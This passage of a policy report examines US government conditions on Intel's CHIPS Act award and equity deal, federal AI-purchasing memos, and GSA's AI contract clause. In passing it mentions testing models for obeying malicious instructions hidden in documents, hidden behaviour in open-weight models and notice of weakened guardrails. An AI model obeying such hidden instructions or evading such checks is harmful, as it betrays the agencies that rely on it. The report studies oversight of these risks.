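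The surviving terms are also harder to monitor. Commerce still receives notices of planned expansion under the guardrails, but it lost its general contractual right to inspect Intel's books and sites. Intel must still obey any wage rules that apply by law, but the contract no longer sets out how it must demonstrate compliance. The ban on using the award for dividends and buybacks probably never restrained Intel much, because the award reimburses money the company has already spent on factories, which frees up other cash for shareholders.

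### Shares in place of conditions

The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion, according to Intel (2025), combining the $5.695 billion left on the award with about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate programme for making military and intelligence chips. Intel was already due to receive all of this money if it met its obligations. In return, the government was to get 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. The market price was $24.80 when the deal was announced. Intel delivered 274.6 million of the shares at once and put the rest in escrow until the Secure Enclave payments arrive.

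The amendment describes the looser terms as "partial consideration" for the shares, meaning that the government gave up its conditions in exchange for equity. Neither prediction from policy feedback theory fits this well, because the proposal came from the president and not from a recipient attacking or defending the rules. CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal* says that Donald Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, on 7 August 2025 over alleged investments in Chinese firms. They met four days later, and Trump suggested that the United States should get a tenth of the company. Intel did gain from the trade, since it got its money sooner and with more freedom to use it, according to Reuters' *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* (2025).

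The government argues that taxpayers should own part of a company they fund. Trump presented the stake as a $10 billion gain for the country, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would strengthen national security and American dominance in AI. GAO valued the stake at $44.6 billion in July 2026, five times its value at the time of the deal. The profit-sharing clauses could have returned at most about $4.5 billion, or 75 percent of the $5.94 billion set aside for the three states they covered. But officials could not have known that the share price would rise so far, and the government would have lost money if it had fallen.

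The deal also gave the government a new way to discourage a sale of the factories. It received a five-year warrant to buy roughly another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent. Intel's finance chief said the warrant was meant to deter such a sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). At the July 2026 price of $103, using the warrant would transfer about $20 billion from other shareholders to the government, which is a much bigger deterrent than having to repay the award. At the August 2025 price, it would have transferred little more than $1 billion, and below $20 a share it would be worthless. The warrant is therefore least effective as a deterrent when Intel is struggling, which is when a sale is most likely.

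The Congressional Research Service notes that critics worry about inefficiency, politicisation and favouritism. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that the deal was unauthorised. It added that having the US government as a major shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76 percent of its revenue.

The stake is a poor replacement for the oversight the government gave up. It carries no right to information, so Commerce has not regained the access to Intel's books that it had as a funder. It also carries no board seat, and the government must vote with Intel's board on most matters.

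The stake also gives Commerce a conflict of interest, because the department holds the shares and enforces both the guardrails and export controls. The conflict looks fairly mild for a clawback. Intel was worth about $450 billion at its July 2026 share price. If it broke the limit on expansion in China and Commerce reclaimed the full $7.865 billion, the repayment alone would reduce Intel's value by less than 2 percent and cost the government about $0.8 billion on its stake. Commerce would still gain overall unless the share price fell by about 18 percent. The conflict is more serious for export controls, because a rule that cut Intel's share price by 10 percent would cost the government $4.5 billion, with no repayment to offset the loss. Officials don't personally receive these sums, but an administration that boasts about its profit on Intel has a political reason to protect it.

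### Changes to other factory awards

Commerce released Intel from exceptionally many obligations, but it reopened other companies' awards too. GAO found that Commerce amended the awards of 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. Nine of them changed their workforce programmes, in some cases to drop requirements to provide childcare. Two changed their milestone dates, and one of those got two extra years to finish two projects. One company besides Intel gave the government a warrant. The closest thing to extra oversight in GAO's account is more detail on when companies should file progress reports on their workforce programmes.

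Staged payment otherwise continued to work. By April 2026, eleven companies had completed 24 milestones, all on time. Of the 125 milestones still in progress, nine were behind their expected dates, but none had passed the date at which the company would lose the payment. Intel had received 60 percent of all the money paid out under the programme, although its award was only a quarter of the total awarded.

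The administration mostly used renegotiation to ask for more investment. Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that federal awards should cover 4 percent or less of a project's value. TSMC and Micron, a US memory-chip maker, brought their awards below that share by promising to build more, and Micron received another $275 million. The Congressional Research Service found no factory award that had been publicly cancelled or reduced by July 2026.

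GlobalFoundries, another US chipmaker, made a similar bargain in October 2026. It agreed to raise its investment in its New York and Vermont plants to $5 billion, and Commerce let it redirect up to $955 million of its existing award to those plants, according to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*. The total award did not increase. The company had said in August 2025 that the government held no stake in it.

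### Cancelled research awards and new terms

Recipients of research money had less bargaining power. Commerce cancelled $7.8 billion of awards from the programme's $11 billion research budget, including $7.4 billion for Natcast, a non-profit that was to run a national semiconductor research centre for ten years.

Commerce argued that Biden administration officials had created Natcast unlawfully, because agencies may not set up corporations without explicit legal authority. It did not accuse Natcast of breaking its terms. Verdict's *US Commerce Department revokes $7.4bn Biden-era grant* reports that the department also called Natcast a "semiconductor slush fund". Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. In December, Commerce ended a $285 million award for another research institute because it did not fit the administration's priorities.

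Staged payment can hurt a company that meets its milestones. One recipient of a $100 million award for research on chip packaging completed milestones from May 2025 onwards but received no payment for them, and it stopped work in February 2026.

These cancellations are a further reason to doubt that statutory terms are safe. Congress required Commerce to establish the research centre, a packaging programme and an industry advisory committee. Those requirements are still law, but much of the work has stopped for now. GAO found that Commerce had no adequate plan for meeting them, and Commerce agreed to produce one.

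Equity is becoming a common term in new awards. Commerce began to consider how much equity a company would offer when setting the size of its award. USA Rare Earth gave shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same size, plus warrants worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. Commerce also received equity for three research awards totalling $900 million, and plans to do the same for about $2 billion of quantum computing awards. Its call for research proposals mentions patent licences and royalties as alternatives to equity. All of these terms give the government a financial return, but that alone does not entitle it to check what the company does.

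### Environmental review and the chip tax credit

Congress has also exempted some chip factories from conditions that usually come with federal money. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they fund, and the process normally lets outsiders object. The Building Chips in America Act of 2024 exempted certain types of CHIPS-funded projects from this review and from a similar one for historic sites.

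The exemption removed an outside check from many projects at once, only two years after the CHIPS Act passed. Factories must still follow pollution laws, and there was a reasonable argument for the exemption, since the Congressional Research Service suggests that planning for environmental effects may have contributed to delays.

The chip tax credit could be worth much more to Intel than the award. When Intel announced the award in 2024, it expected to claim a credit of up to 25 percent on more than $100 billion of investment, which could be worth $25 billion, about three times the award. A 2025 budget law raised the rate to 35 percent. If the higher rate applied to $100 billion of Intel's spending, the increase alone would be worth $10 billion, more than the award.

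Enlarging the credit weakens the Commerce Department's position in grant negotiations, because a company that dislikes a grant's conditions can turn it down and still claim the credit. When Commerce set the original awards, it took into account the expected credit, which was then 25 percent. It could have asked for stricter terms in return for the extra 10 percentage points, but companies were entitled to the increase whether or not they agreed. The credit is available only for projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026, so Congress could add conditions if it extends the credit.

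## White House rules for federal agencies that buy AI

Factory subsidies put conditions on the few companies that win an award, but purchasing rules can affect every company that sells AI to a federal agency. Most federal rules on buying AI come from memos that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sends to agencies. The memos bind the agencies, not the companies, so suppliers encounter them as contract terms and requests for documents.

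OMB issued five main memos between March 2024 and December 2025, two under Joe Biden and three under Donald Trump. Their requirements do not apply to AI in national security systems. This exclusion probably covers much of the military AI at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms.

### The 2024 memos

The first memo, M-24-10, is *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Shalanda Young, Biden's budget director. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI or stop using it. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions, and get a review from an office that had not helped develop it. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review it at least once a year,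 and train its operators.

Agencies had extra duties when they used rights-impacting AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets benefits. They had to check whether it worked less well for some demographic groups, consult the communities it affected, and notify people when it led to a decision against them. Where practicable, they also had to let people choose a human instead.

M-24-10's provisions on purchasing were mostly recommendations. The memo encouraged agencies buying generative AI to require the results of "internal or external testing", including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A developer could meet such a requirement with its own tests.

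*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), issued in September as memo M-24-18, covered AI contracts. Agencies had until 1 November to identify their contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI and until 1 December to make them comply. For other AI contracts, the memo applied to solicitations issued from late March 2025. The Trump administration replaced it on 3 April, eleven days after that part took effect.

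### What changed in April 2025

The rules on using AI are now in M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo by Trump's budget director, Russell Vought. It merged the two Biden-era categories into "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, public services, health or critical infrastructure. The table compares the duties in M-25-21 with those in M-24-10.

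| Duty in 2024 | Outcome | Form since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Special rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | Renamed | Special rules for high-impact AI |
| Testing before use | Kept | Much the same |
| Impact assessment | Kept | Adds a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Review by someone outside the development team | Kept | Part of the impact assessment |
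| Monitoring | Kept but loosened | "Periodic" human review, no longer at least once a year |
| Operator training and human oversight | Kept | Much the same |
| Human review and appeals | Kept and widened | Covers all high-impact AI, "when appropriate" |
| Consulting affected communities | Reduced | A way for users and the public to give feedback |
| Testing for disparities between demographic groups | Dropped as a separate duty | The impact assessment covers data on protected groups and plans to limit unlawful discrimination, where relevant |
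| Notifying people of adverse decisions | Dropped | None |
| Letting people opt out | Dropped | Only in pilot programmes, when possible |

Most checks that agencies carry out themselves survived. The biggest losses were duties that helped the public find out about a system or avoid it. People can still appeal, but someone who doesn't know AI contributed to a decision is less likely to challenge it.

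Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the Trump administration also kept the chief AI officers, agency governance boards and public inventories of AI uses. One reason is probably that the AI in Government Act of 2020 had required OMB to issue this kind of guidance. The new administration could therefore rewrite the memo but not simply withdraw it. The Act also requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. However, Congress left most of the guidance's content to OMB, so the Act does more to ensure that rules exist than that they are strict.

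### Contract terms for AI

Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) sets the purchasing rules. They apply to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025 and to older contracts when an agency renews or extends them. Contracts must permanently bar suppliers from using non-public agency data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must also try to avoid depending on one supplier. Government policy is to buy American AI as far as the law allows.

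Contracts must let the agency regularly monitor a system's performance and risks, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The contracts must also comply with the minimum practices for high-impact AI. OMB encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers carry out their own regular risk assessments.

M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. That could be a large gap, given how much AI reaches agencies through software upgrades.

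Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a system that flags suspicious claims. OMB lists fraud detection in government services as a presumed high-impact use, so the agency should identify it as such before starting market research. The agency must test the system before deployment. If the supplier won't share the underlying model, the agency can query it and check the answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results. An official must sign to accept the risk, and claimants must be able to appeal where appropriate. Under the 2024 rules, the agency would also have had to compare results across demographic groups and, in most cases, tell claimants when the system had counted against them.

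### The "unbiased AI" memo

The fifth memo, M-26-04, is Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It carries out Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and covers every large language model that an agency buys, whatever the use. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts and must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

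Agencies must request four things from each supplier:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

If the planned use calls for it, agencies can ask for more information, such as the results of bias tests, the model's standing instructions, or changes the developer made to comply with state or foreign regulations. OMB tells them to avoid demanding highly sensitive material such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Unlike M-25-22, the memo requires agencies to ask about language models inside other software.

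Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both objections seem fair. An agency can request the results of a supplier's bias tests, but the memo does not require an outsider to repeat the tests. Agencies must change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should change a contract before extending it.

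The penalties for violations are stronger than the checks on compliance. Agencies should label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract for default if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. The label may also help the government in False Claims Act cases, because the Act covers only falsehoods that are material to payment. However, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label does not by itself prove materiality. M-25-21 specifies no comparable penalty for suppliers, but it requires agencies to stop using a high-impact system that fails the minimum practices.

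Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter carrying out the memo on 8 May, though it may have taken other steps earlier. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

### Waivers and other exits

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if complying would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...". The officer must put the decision in writing, base it on a risk assessment of that system, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The officer cannot delegate the decision and must recertify the waiver every year. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, as far as law and government policy allow.

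These rules are almost the same as in 2024. They are fairly strict on paper, but they give the officer a lot of discretion over what counts as "unacceptable", and the officer's job also includes promoting AI in the agency. Some agencies have stricter rules. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

M-24-10 also let OMB give an agency up to one extra year for a system that could not feasibly comply in time. M-25-21 has no extensions, but it gave agencies a year to comply and created an exemption for pilot programmes. The chief AI officer must approve each pilot. Pilots must be of "limited scale and duration", but the memo sets no maximum for either.

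An agency can also avoid the practices by deciding that a system is not high-impact. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could make that decision for uses on OMB's list, and had to document a risk assessment and report to OMB within 30 days. Since 2025 another official has been able to make it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the decision if it asks. The agency must still publish a summary, and the chief AI officer can overrule the official. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, found in 2025 that some agencies used much more elaborate procedures than others to decide which uses were high-impact.

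Reclassifying a system is therefore easier than getting a waiver, and it removes the requirement to follow any of the practices. An agency with a troublesome system has good reason to reclassify it before seeking a waiver, so a low number of waivers does not show that agencies are complying.

### The April 2026 deadline

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the risk management requirements for high-impact AI. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

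The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, by far the most among the agencies whose numbers FedScoop gives. These uses include systems that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. The department retired another four uses or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, where the practices do not yet apply. The Department of Labor reported that it had paused or ended every use that did not comply, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

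Other claims of compliance look weaker. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed monitoring as still under development and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department retired one high-impact use and listed no appeals process for its other two. The General Services Administration (GSA) said it had not had to end any use, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk.

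The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system. These decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant is not usually the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but the agencies made them around the time the label began to carry duties.

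The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services did not answer FedScoop or post updated inventories. Homeland Security's AI uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations. A partial government shutdown had limited the department for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

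FedScoop identified only one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects waivers to become more common as agencies refine their approach. FedScoop does not give a government-wide total for waivers or count the extensions granted under the 2024 memo.

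As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public, government-wide audit of compliance with the April deadline. Most of the available evidence comes from the agencies themselves. The NASA case suggests that even comparing agencies' statements with their inventories would reveal problems. Testing whether the systems work as described would require much more access.

### How far a president can use purchasing power

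The OMB memos mostly concern the products agencies buy and use. Presidents have also used federal contracts to change how companies behave more generally, usually under the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The Act's stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient" purchasing system, and it lets the president issue policies the president considers necessary to carry it out.

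The most generous reading of the president's power over federal purchasing comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld Jimmy Carter's order requiring large contractors to follow his otherwise voluntary limits on wages and prices. The court required a close enough link between the order and economical purchasing, and found one because lower inflation would reduce what the government paid. The same court set a limit in 1996, when it struck down Bill Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers because the order conflicted with federal labour law.

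Two Biden orders in 2021 led to a new round of cases. One required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and the other set a $15 minimum wage for work on federal contracts. Most of the appeals concerned whether to block an order while the case continued, so the courts were often ruling on whether the order was likely to be lawful.

| Appeals court | Vaccine mandate | $15 minimum wage |
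|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Against the president (2022) | For the president (2025) |
| Sixth Circuit | Against (2023) | No ruling |
| Ninth Circuit | For (2023), later vacated as moot | Against (2024) |
| Tenth Circuit | No ruling | For (2024) |
| Eleventh Circuit | Against (2022) | No ruling |

The government defended the vaccine mandate by arguing that healthier workers would miss fewer days and complete contracts more efficiently. The Sixth Circuit answered that the Act concerns the efficiency of the government's purchasing, not of contractors' workforces. The Fifth Circuit treated the mandate as a "major question", which requires clear authorisation from Congress. It later accepted the minimum wage order, partly because that order regulated employers' conduct, not employees' medical decisions.

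The Supreme Court never resolved the disagreement. Biden withdrew the vaccine mandate in May 2023. The Court declined to hear the Tenth Circuit wage case in January 2025, and Trump revoked the wage order that March.

### Could agencies require outside safety tests?

Suppose a president ordered agencies to buy AI only from developers whose models had passed safety tests run by an outside body. The order's chances in court would depend heavily on which models it covered and what the tests measured.

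The safest version would cover only the model for sale and test it for faults that could harm the agency, such as leaking its data or obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. Even the courts that ruled against the vaccine mandate would probably accept this, because it resembles an ordinary product specification.

Testing whether the same model endangers the public, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, would be harder to justify as economical purchasing. The government could plausibly argue that a model with such a flaw might have to be withdrawn suddenly, disrupting the agencies that use it. That argument still concerns a product the government is buying.

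An order covering all of a developer's models, including those it never sells to the government, would be much harder to defend in court. The government would have to argue that safer developers make more reliable suppliers, which is close to the argument about healthier workers that failed in three appeals courts. Its best precedent would be *Kahn*, because Carter's limits also applied to business that contractors did with private customers. A court that saw the order as a way to regulate the whole AI industry might well require clear authorisation from Congress.

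Other laws would constrain even the narrow version. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 allows an agency to restrict competition only as far as its needs require. If only three developers could pass the test, a rejected bidder could challenge it, and the agency would have to show why it was needed. Officials must also normally seek public comment before adopting a purchasing policy that imposes significant costs on contractors, although they can waive this step in urgent cases.

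Even if the rule survived a court challenge, the next president could revoke it, and a company could avoid it by giving up federal sales. A president could not revoke a statute. If it applied to all developers, not only to contractors, a statute could also bind companies that gave up federal sales.

No such federal rule appears to exist, and no formal proposal for one appears to have been public by early December 2026. The closest provision in the OMB memos was M-24-10's advice to require test results for generative AI. That advice allowed internal tests and set no pass mark, and the purchasing advice in M-25-21 does not repeat it.

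### The government-wide purchasing regulation

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not yet reflect the memos. In 2024 OMB planned to work with members of the FAR Council and others to decide whether AI purchasing needed further rules, according to M-24-18. The council's proposed rules of June 2026 cover general matters such as competition, planning, contract terminations and bid protests, as Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports.

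No federal acquisition rule covers how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). An agency could therefore face detailed rules when it buys a language model but no specific acquisition rule when it uses one to help choose between suppliers. M-25-21 would still apply if that use counted as high-impact.

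The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and suppliers struggle to combine the AI memos with the FAR, especially when working out when during a purchase to assess risks. A standard FAR clause could settle some of these questions for all agencies. For now, the nearest equivalent is a clause that GSA issued in October 2026 as a deviation ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

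## The General Services Administration's AI contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, so one clause in its standard terms can apply to much of the federal AI market. GSA published a draft AI clause in March 2026, a heavily revised draft in June, and a final text that became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Companies, trade associations and civil liberties groups commented during this process, so readers can see which of their requests GSA accepted.

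Clause 552.239-7001 puts some of the White House memos' requirements into contracts. Most of it protects government data. It also requires suppliers to report weakened safety guardrails and lets agencies test the models they buy.

### Why one clause reaches so many suppliers

GSA's best-known contracts form the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of commercial products and services on terms GSA has already negotiated. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that GSA intended the clause for the Schedule, its governmentwide contracts and OASIS+, a group of contracts for professional services. GSA also negotiates discounts directly with AI developers. Agencies can now get 40 percent off usage of Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026).

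Many of the affected companies don't develop models themselves. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool runs on another company's model, which the seller uses under click-through terms it cannot negotiate. The March draft would have made the seller responsible for the model provider's compliance.

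GSA planned to add the draft clause to existing Schedule contracts through a periodic update. Each contractor would have had 60 days to accept it or lose access to the Schedule. Few companies could have refused the clause once it was in force, so contractors had good reason to oppose it while GSA was still drafting it. Their main alternative was to sell to agencies through other channels, and some warned GSA that they might.

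### From March to October

The March text is GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares it with the June draft. The best accounts of the October text are by Will, a FedScoop reporter, and by the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

| Term | March draft | June draft | October clause |
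|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | All for "AI capabilities" | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature |
| Government's licence | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes of the contract or order | No reported change from June |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Suppliers must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Some open models exempt from flow-down of these rules |
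| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to be truthful and neutral | Suppliers "must ensure" both | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Duties on other companies | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Four types of company, each with its own flow-down clause | Flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Open models | No special treatment | Incidental open-source components allowed if they add no foreign-control risk | Separate rules for fully open and open-weight models |
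| Cost of shutting down a system after termination | Contractor liable, with no cap | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |
| Power to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Security incidents and any known violation | Material violations |

The licence was the most contentious term in the March draft, which also barred a model from refusing requests because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA published the draft in the same week that the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for rejecting similar wording, and Baker Botts argued that it turned the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for all AI vendors. GSA dropped both terms in June after criticism from industry, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding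 Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

PSC (2026), a contractors' association that had commented on the March draft, welcomed the narrower licence. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, still wanted GSA to remove the word "irrevocable" from it.

The ban on refusals would probably have made models less safe. Suppliers use refusals to stop models from helping with dangerous tasks, and the same draft required suppliers to report any weakening of safety guardrails. Baker Botts noted that the ban also conflicted with the draft's demand for truthful answers, because models often refuse questions they cannot answer reliably.

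The ban on foreign components was impractical. Baker Botts described a typical American system with training data labelled in Kenya, chips made in Taiwan and open-source components from laboratories around the world. The March draft, read literally, would have excluded such a system.

### What commenters asked for in the summer

GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register, held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by the 3 August deadline. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) summarises the main disputes. One of the most detailed submissions is *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell through GSA contracts. The table compares some of the requests with the October text.

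| Request | Who made it | Result in October |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI tools that contractors use internally | Coalition | Accepted, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |
| Replace the absolute duty of truthfulness with reasonable efforts | Coalition, Business Software Alliance | Accepted |
| Protect contractors' independently developed material, even if it postdates the contract | Coalition | Accepted |
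| Attach duties to companies that handle government data | Nvidia | Accepted |
| Lift foreign-control rules from open-source and open-weight AI | Business Software Alliance | Partly accepted, but not for open-weight models |
| Drop the 72-hour notice of violations or limit it to risks to government data | Coalition | Limited to material violations |
| Exempt AI features in commercial software | Coalition, Business Software Alliance | Rejected for document and productivity tools |
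| Replace undisclosed government tests with widely available ones | Business Software Alliance | Rejected; agencies may use their own benchmarks |
| Withdraw the rule | Palantir | Rejected |

A match between a request and a change does not prove that the commenter caused it, because several groups often wanted the same thing. Some of the wording is very close to what was requested, though. The Coalition proposed that contractors use "commercially reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model prioritises truthfulness, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The October clause requires "reasonable efforts" to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity".

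Companies also disagreed about who should bear the duties that remained. Nvidia, which publishes models that others can download, objected to placing duties on publishers that might never see government data. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. The Business Software Alliance wanted the clause to cover model developers and exempt most companies that build software on their models.

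Nvidia benefited most from this dispute. The October duties flow down only to subcontractors that handle government data, while the main contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. If a contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may have no duties under the clause.

This lobbying mostly supports the prediction that recipients will attack a condition while keeping the money. Companies split into groups, but each was trying to shift the burden onto another. None of these commenters defended the clause as giving them an advantage over less careful competitors. That could still change, because as of August nobody had spent much on complying with the final terms.

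### Open models

The October clause classifies open models by how much their developers publish. A model is "fully open" if its architecture, weights, code and training data are available for inspection. It is "open-weight" if the developer publishes the weights but not the code and data used to train it. Contractors need not pass the foreign-control rules down to fully open models or open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

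Nvidia had pointed GSA to a letter from more than 230 companies urging protection for open-weight models, and PSC called the flow-down duties unworkable for the models' developers. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), another trade group, also asked GSA to exclude developers of open models. They got much of what they wanted, because the flow-down duties no longer apply to a developer that never handles government data.

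GSA had a reasonable argument for keeping the distinction. Outsiders can look for signs of manipulation in published training data, but hidden behaviour is much harder to find from the weights alone. Still, few developers publish all their training data, so the exception for fully open models may help only a small number of products. The Business Software Alliance also complained that a model's origins are hard to trace after fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

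### Terms that became stricter

The final clause expanded the government's power to suspend a model in October, letting it suspend use "at any time". Both drafts had allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. Suppliers are unlikely to have asked for this change.

Suspension is a strong remedy when agencies pay by usage with no minimum purchase, as they can for Claude, because the supplier's income from that agency stops immediately. It works much like withholding a staged payment. It is less useful when the agency cannot easily replace the supplier's model.

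The October clause also explicitly covers document and productivity tools with language-model features. The June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products and gave a word processor as an example. The White House purchasing memo has a similar exemption, so the clause may now cover some software the memo exempts.

The June draft had already tightened other terms. It changed the "unbiased AI" duty from "commercial efforts" to an absolute requirement, which GSA softened again in October. It also introduced the 72-hour notice of violations. The law firm PilieroMazza concluded that the June draft covered fewer contractors but imposed "far more detailed and enforceable" obligations on them.

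The protection of data about how agencies use AI also became clearer. At the July listening session, procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman proposed a three-part test: whether information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could work that out by combining several records. The October definition of "government usage context" nearly matches her test. A log showing that an agency suddenly began asking about one country's ports could count, even if no single query was sensitive.

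### Notice of weaker guardrails

A contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes outputs less accurate. The March draft contained almost the same requirement, which remained after two rounds of comments.

According to Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post on what private buyers can learn from the clause, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm found. Zava points out that the contractor has seven days from the date it identifies the change, so the notice may arrive after the change takes effect. If a developer weakened a model on 1 March and the contractor identified the change on 20 March, the agency might not hear about it until 27 March.

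This gives contractors a reason to test their models less, because those that test more often will find more changes to report. The duty would be stronger if it included a minimum testing schedule, or if the seven days began when the developer made the change.

Agencies get more warning when a contractor replaces a model. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to offer access to the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major version change, or 15 days before a minor one. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and use best efforts to arrange access. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice of one Claude model's planned retirement in November 2026, which would allow a 30-day trial if the contractor acted promptly.

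### Notice of violations

A contractor must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The June draft required notice of "any known non-adherence". The Coalition objected that this included trivial paperwork errors and would send officers too many useless notices. The objection is fair, but limiting the duty to material violations lets the contractor decide first which violations are serious.

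That judgment could also have legal consequences, because False Claims Act cases depend on materiality. A company might worry that calling its own violation "material" would help a whistleblower's case. The word could mean something different in the contract, but a cautious lawyer may still advise the company to treat borderline violations as minor. GSA could reduce the problem by listing violations that contractors must always report, such as sending government data to an unauthorised company.

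### The government's own tests

The clause allows the government to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. The government can use its own benchmarks and test the system as configured for government users. Testing the configured system matters because a model may behave differently with a company's filters and instructions than without them.

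This is the strongest oversight term in the clause because it allows a check that the supplier does not control. The White House memo on "unbiased AI" relies heavily on documents and test results from suppliers. The March draft of GSA's clause said contractors "must provide" the tools for automated testing. Zava reports that they now need only make best efforts, so a contractor whose product lacks a suitable interface has some room to delay.

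The clause does not require agencies to run tests. An agency that chooses to test needs staff who can design the tests, and the small companies that resell models are unlikely to do this for the agency. The right to test covers the product the government uses and gives no access to the developer's unreleased models. The June draft expressly protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure.

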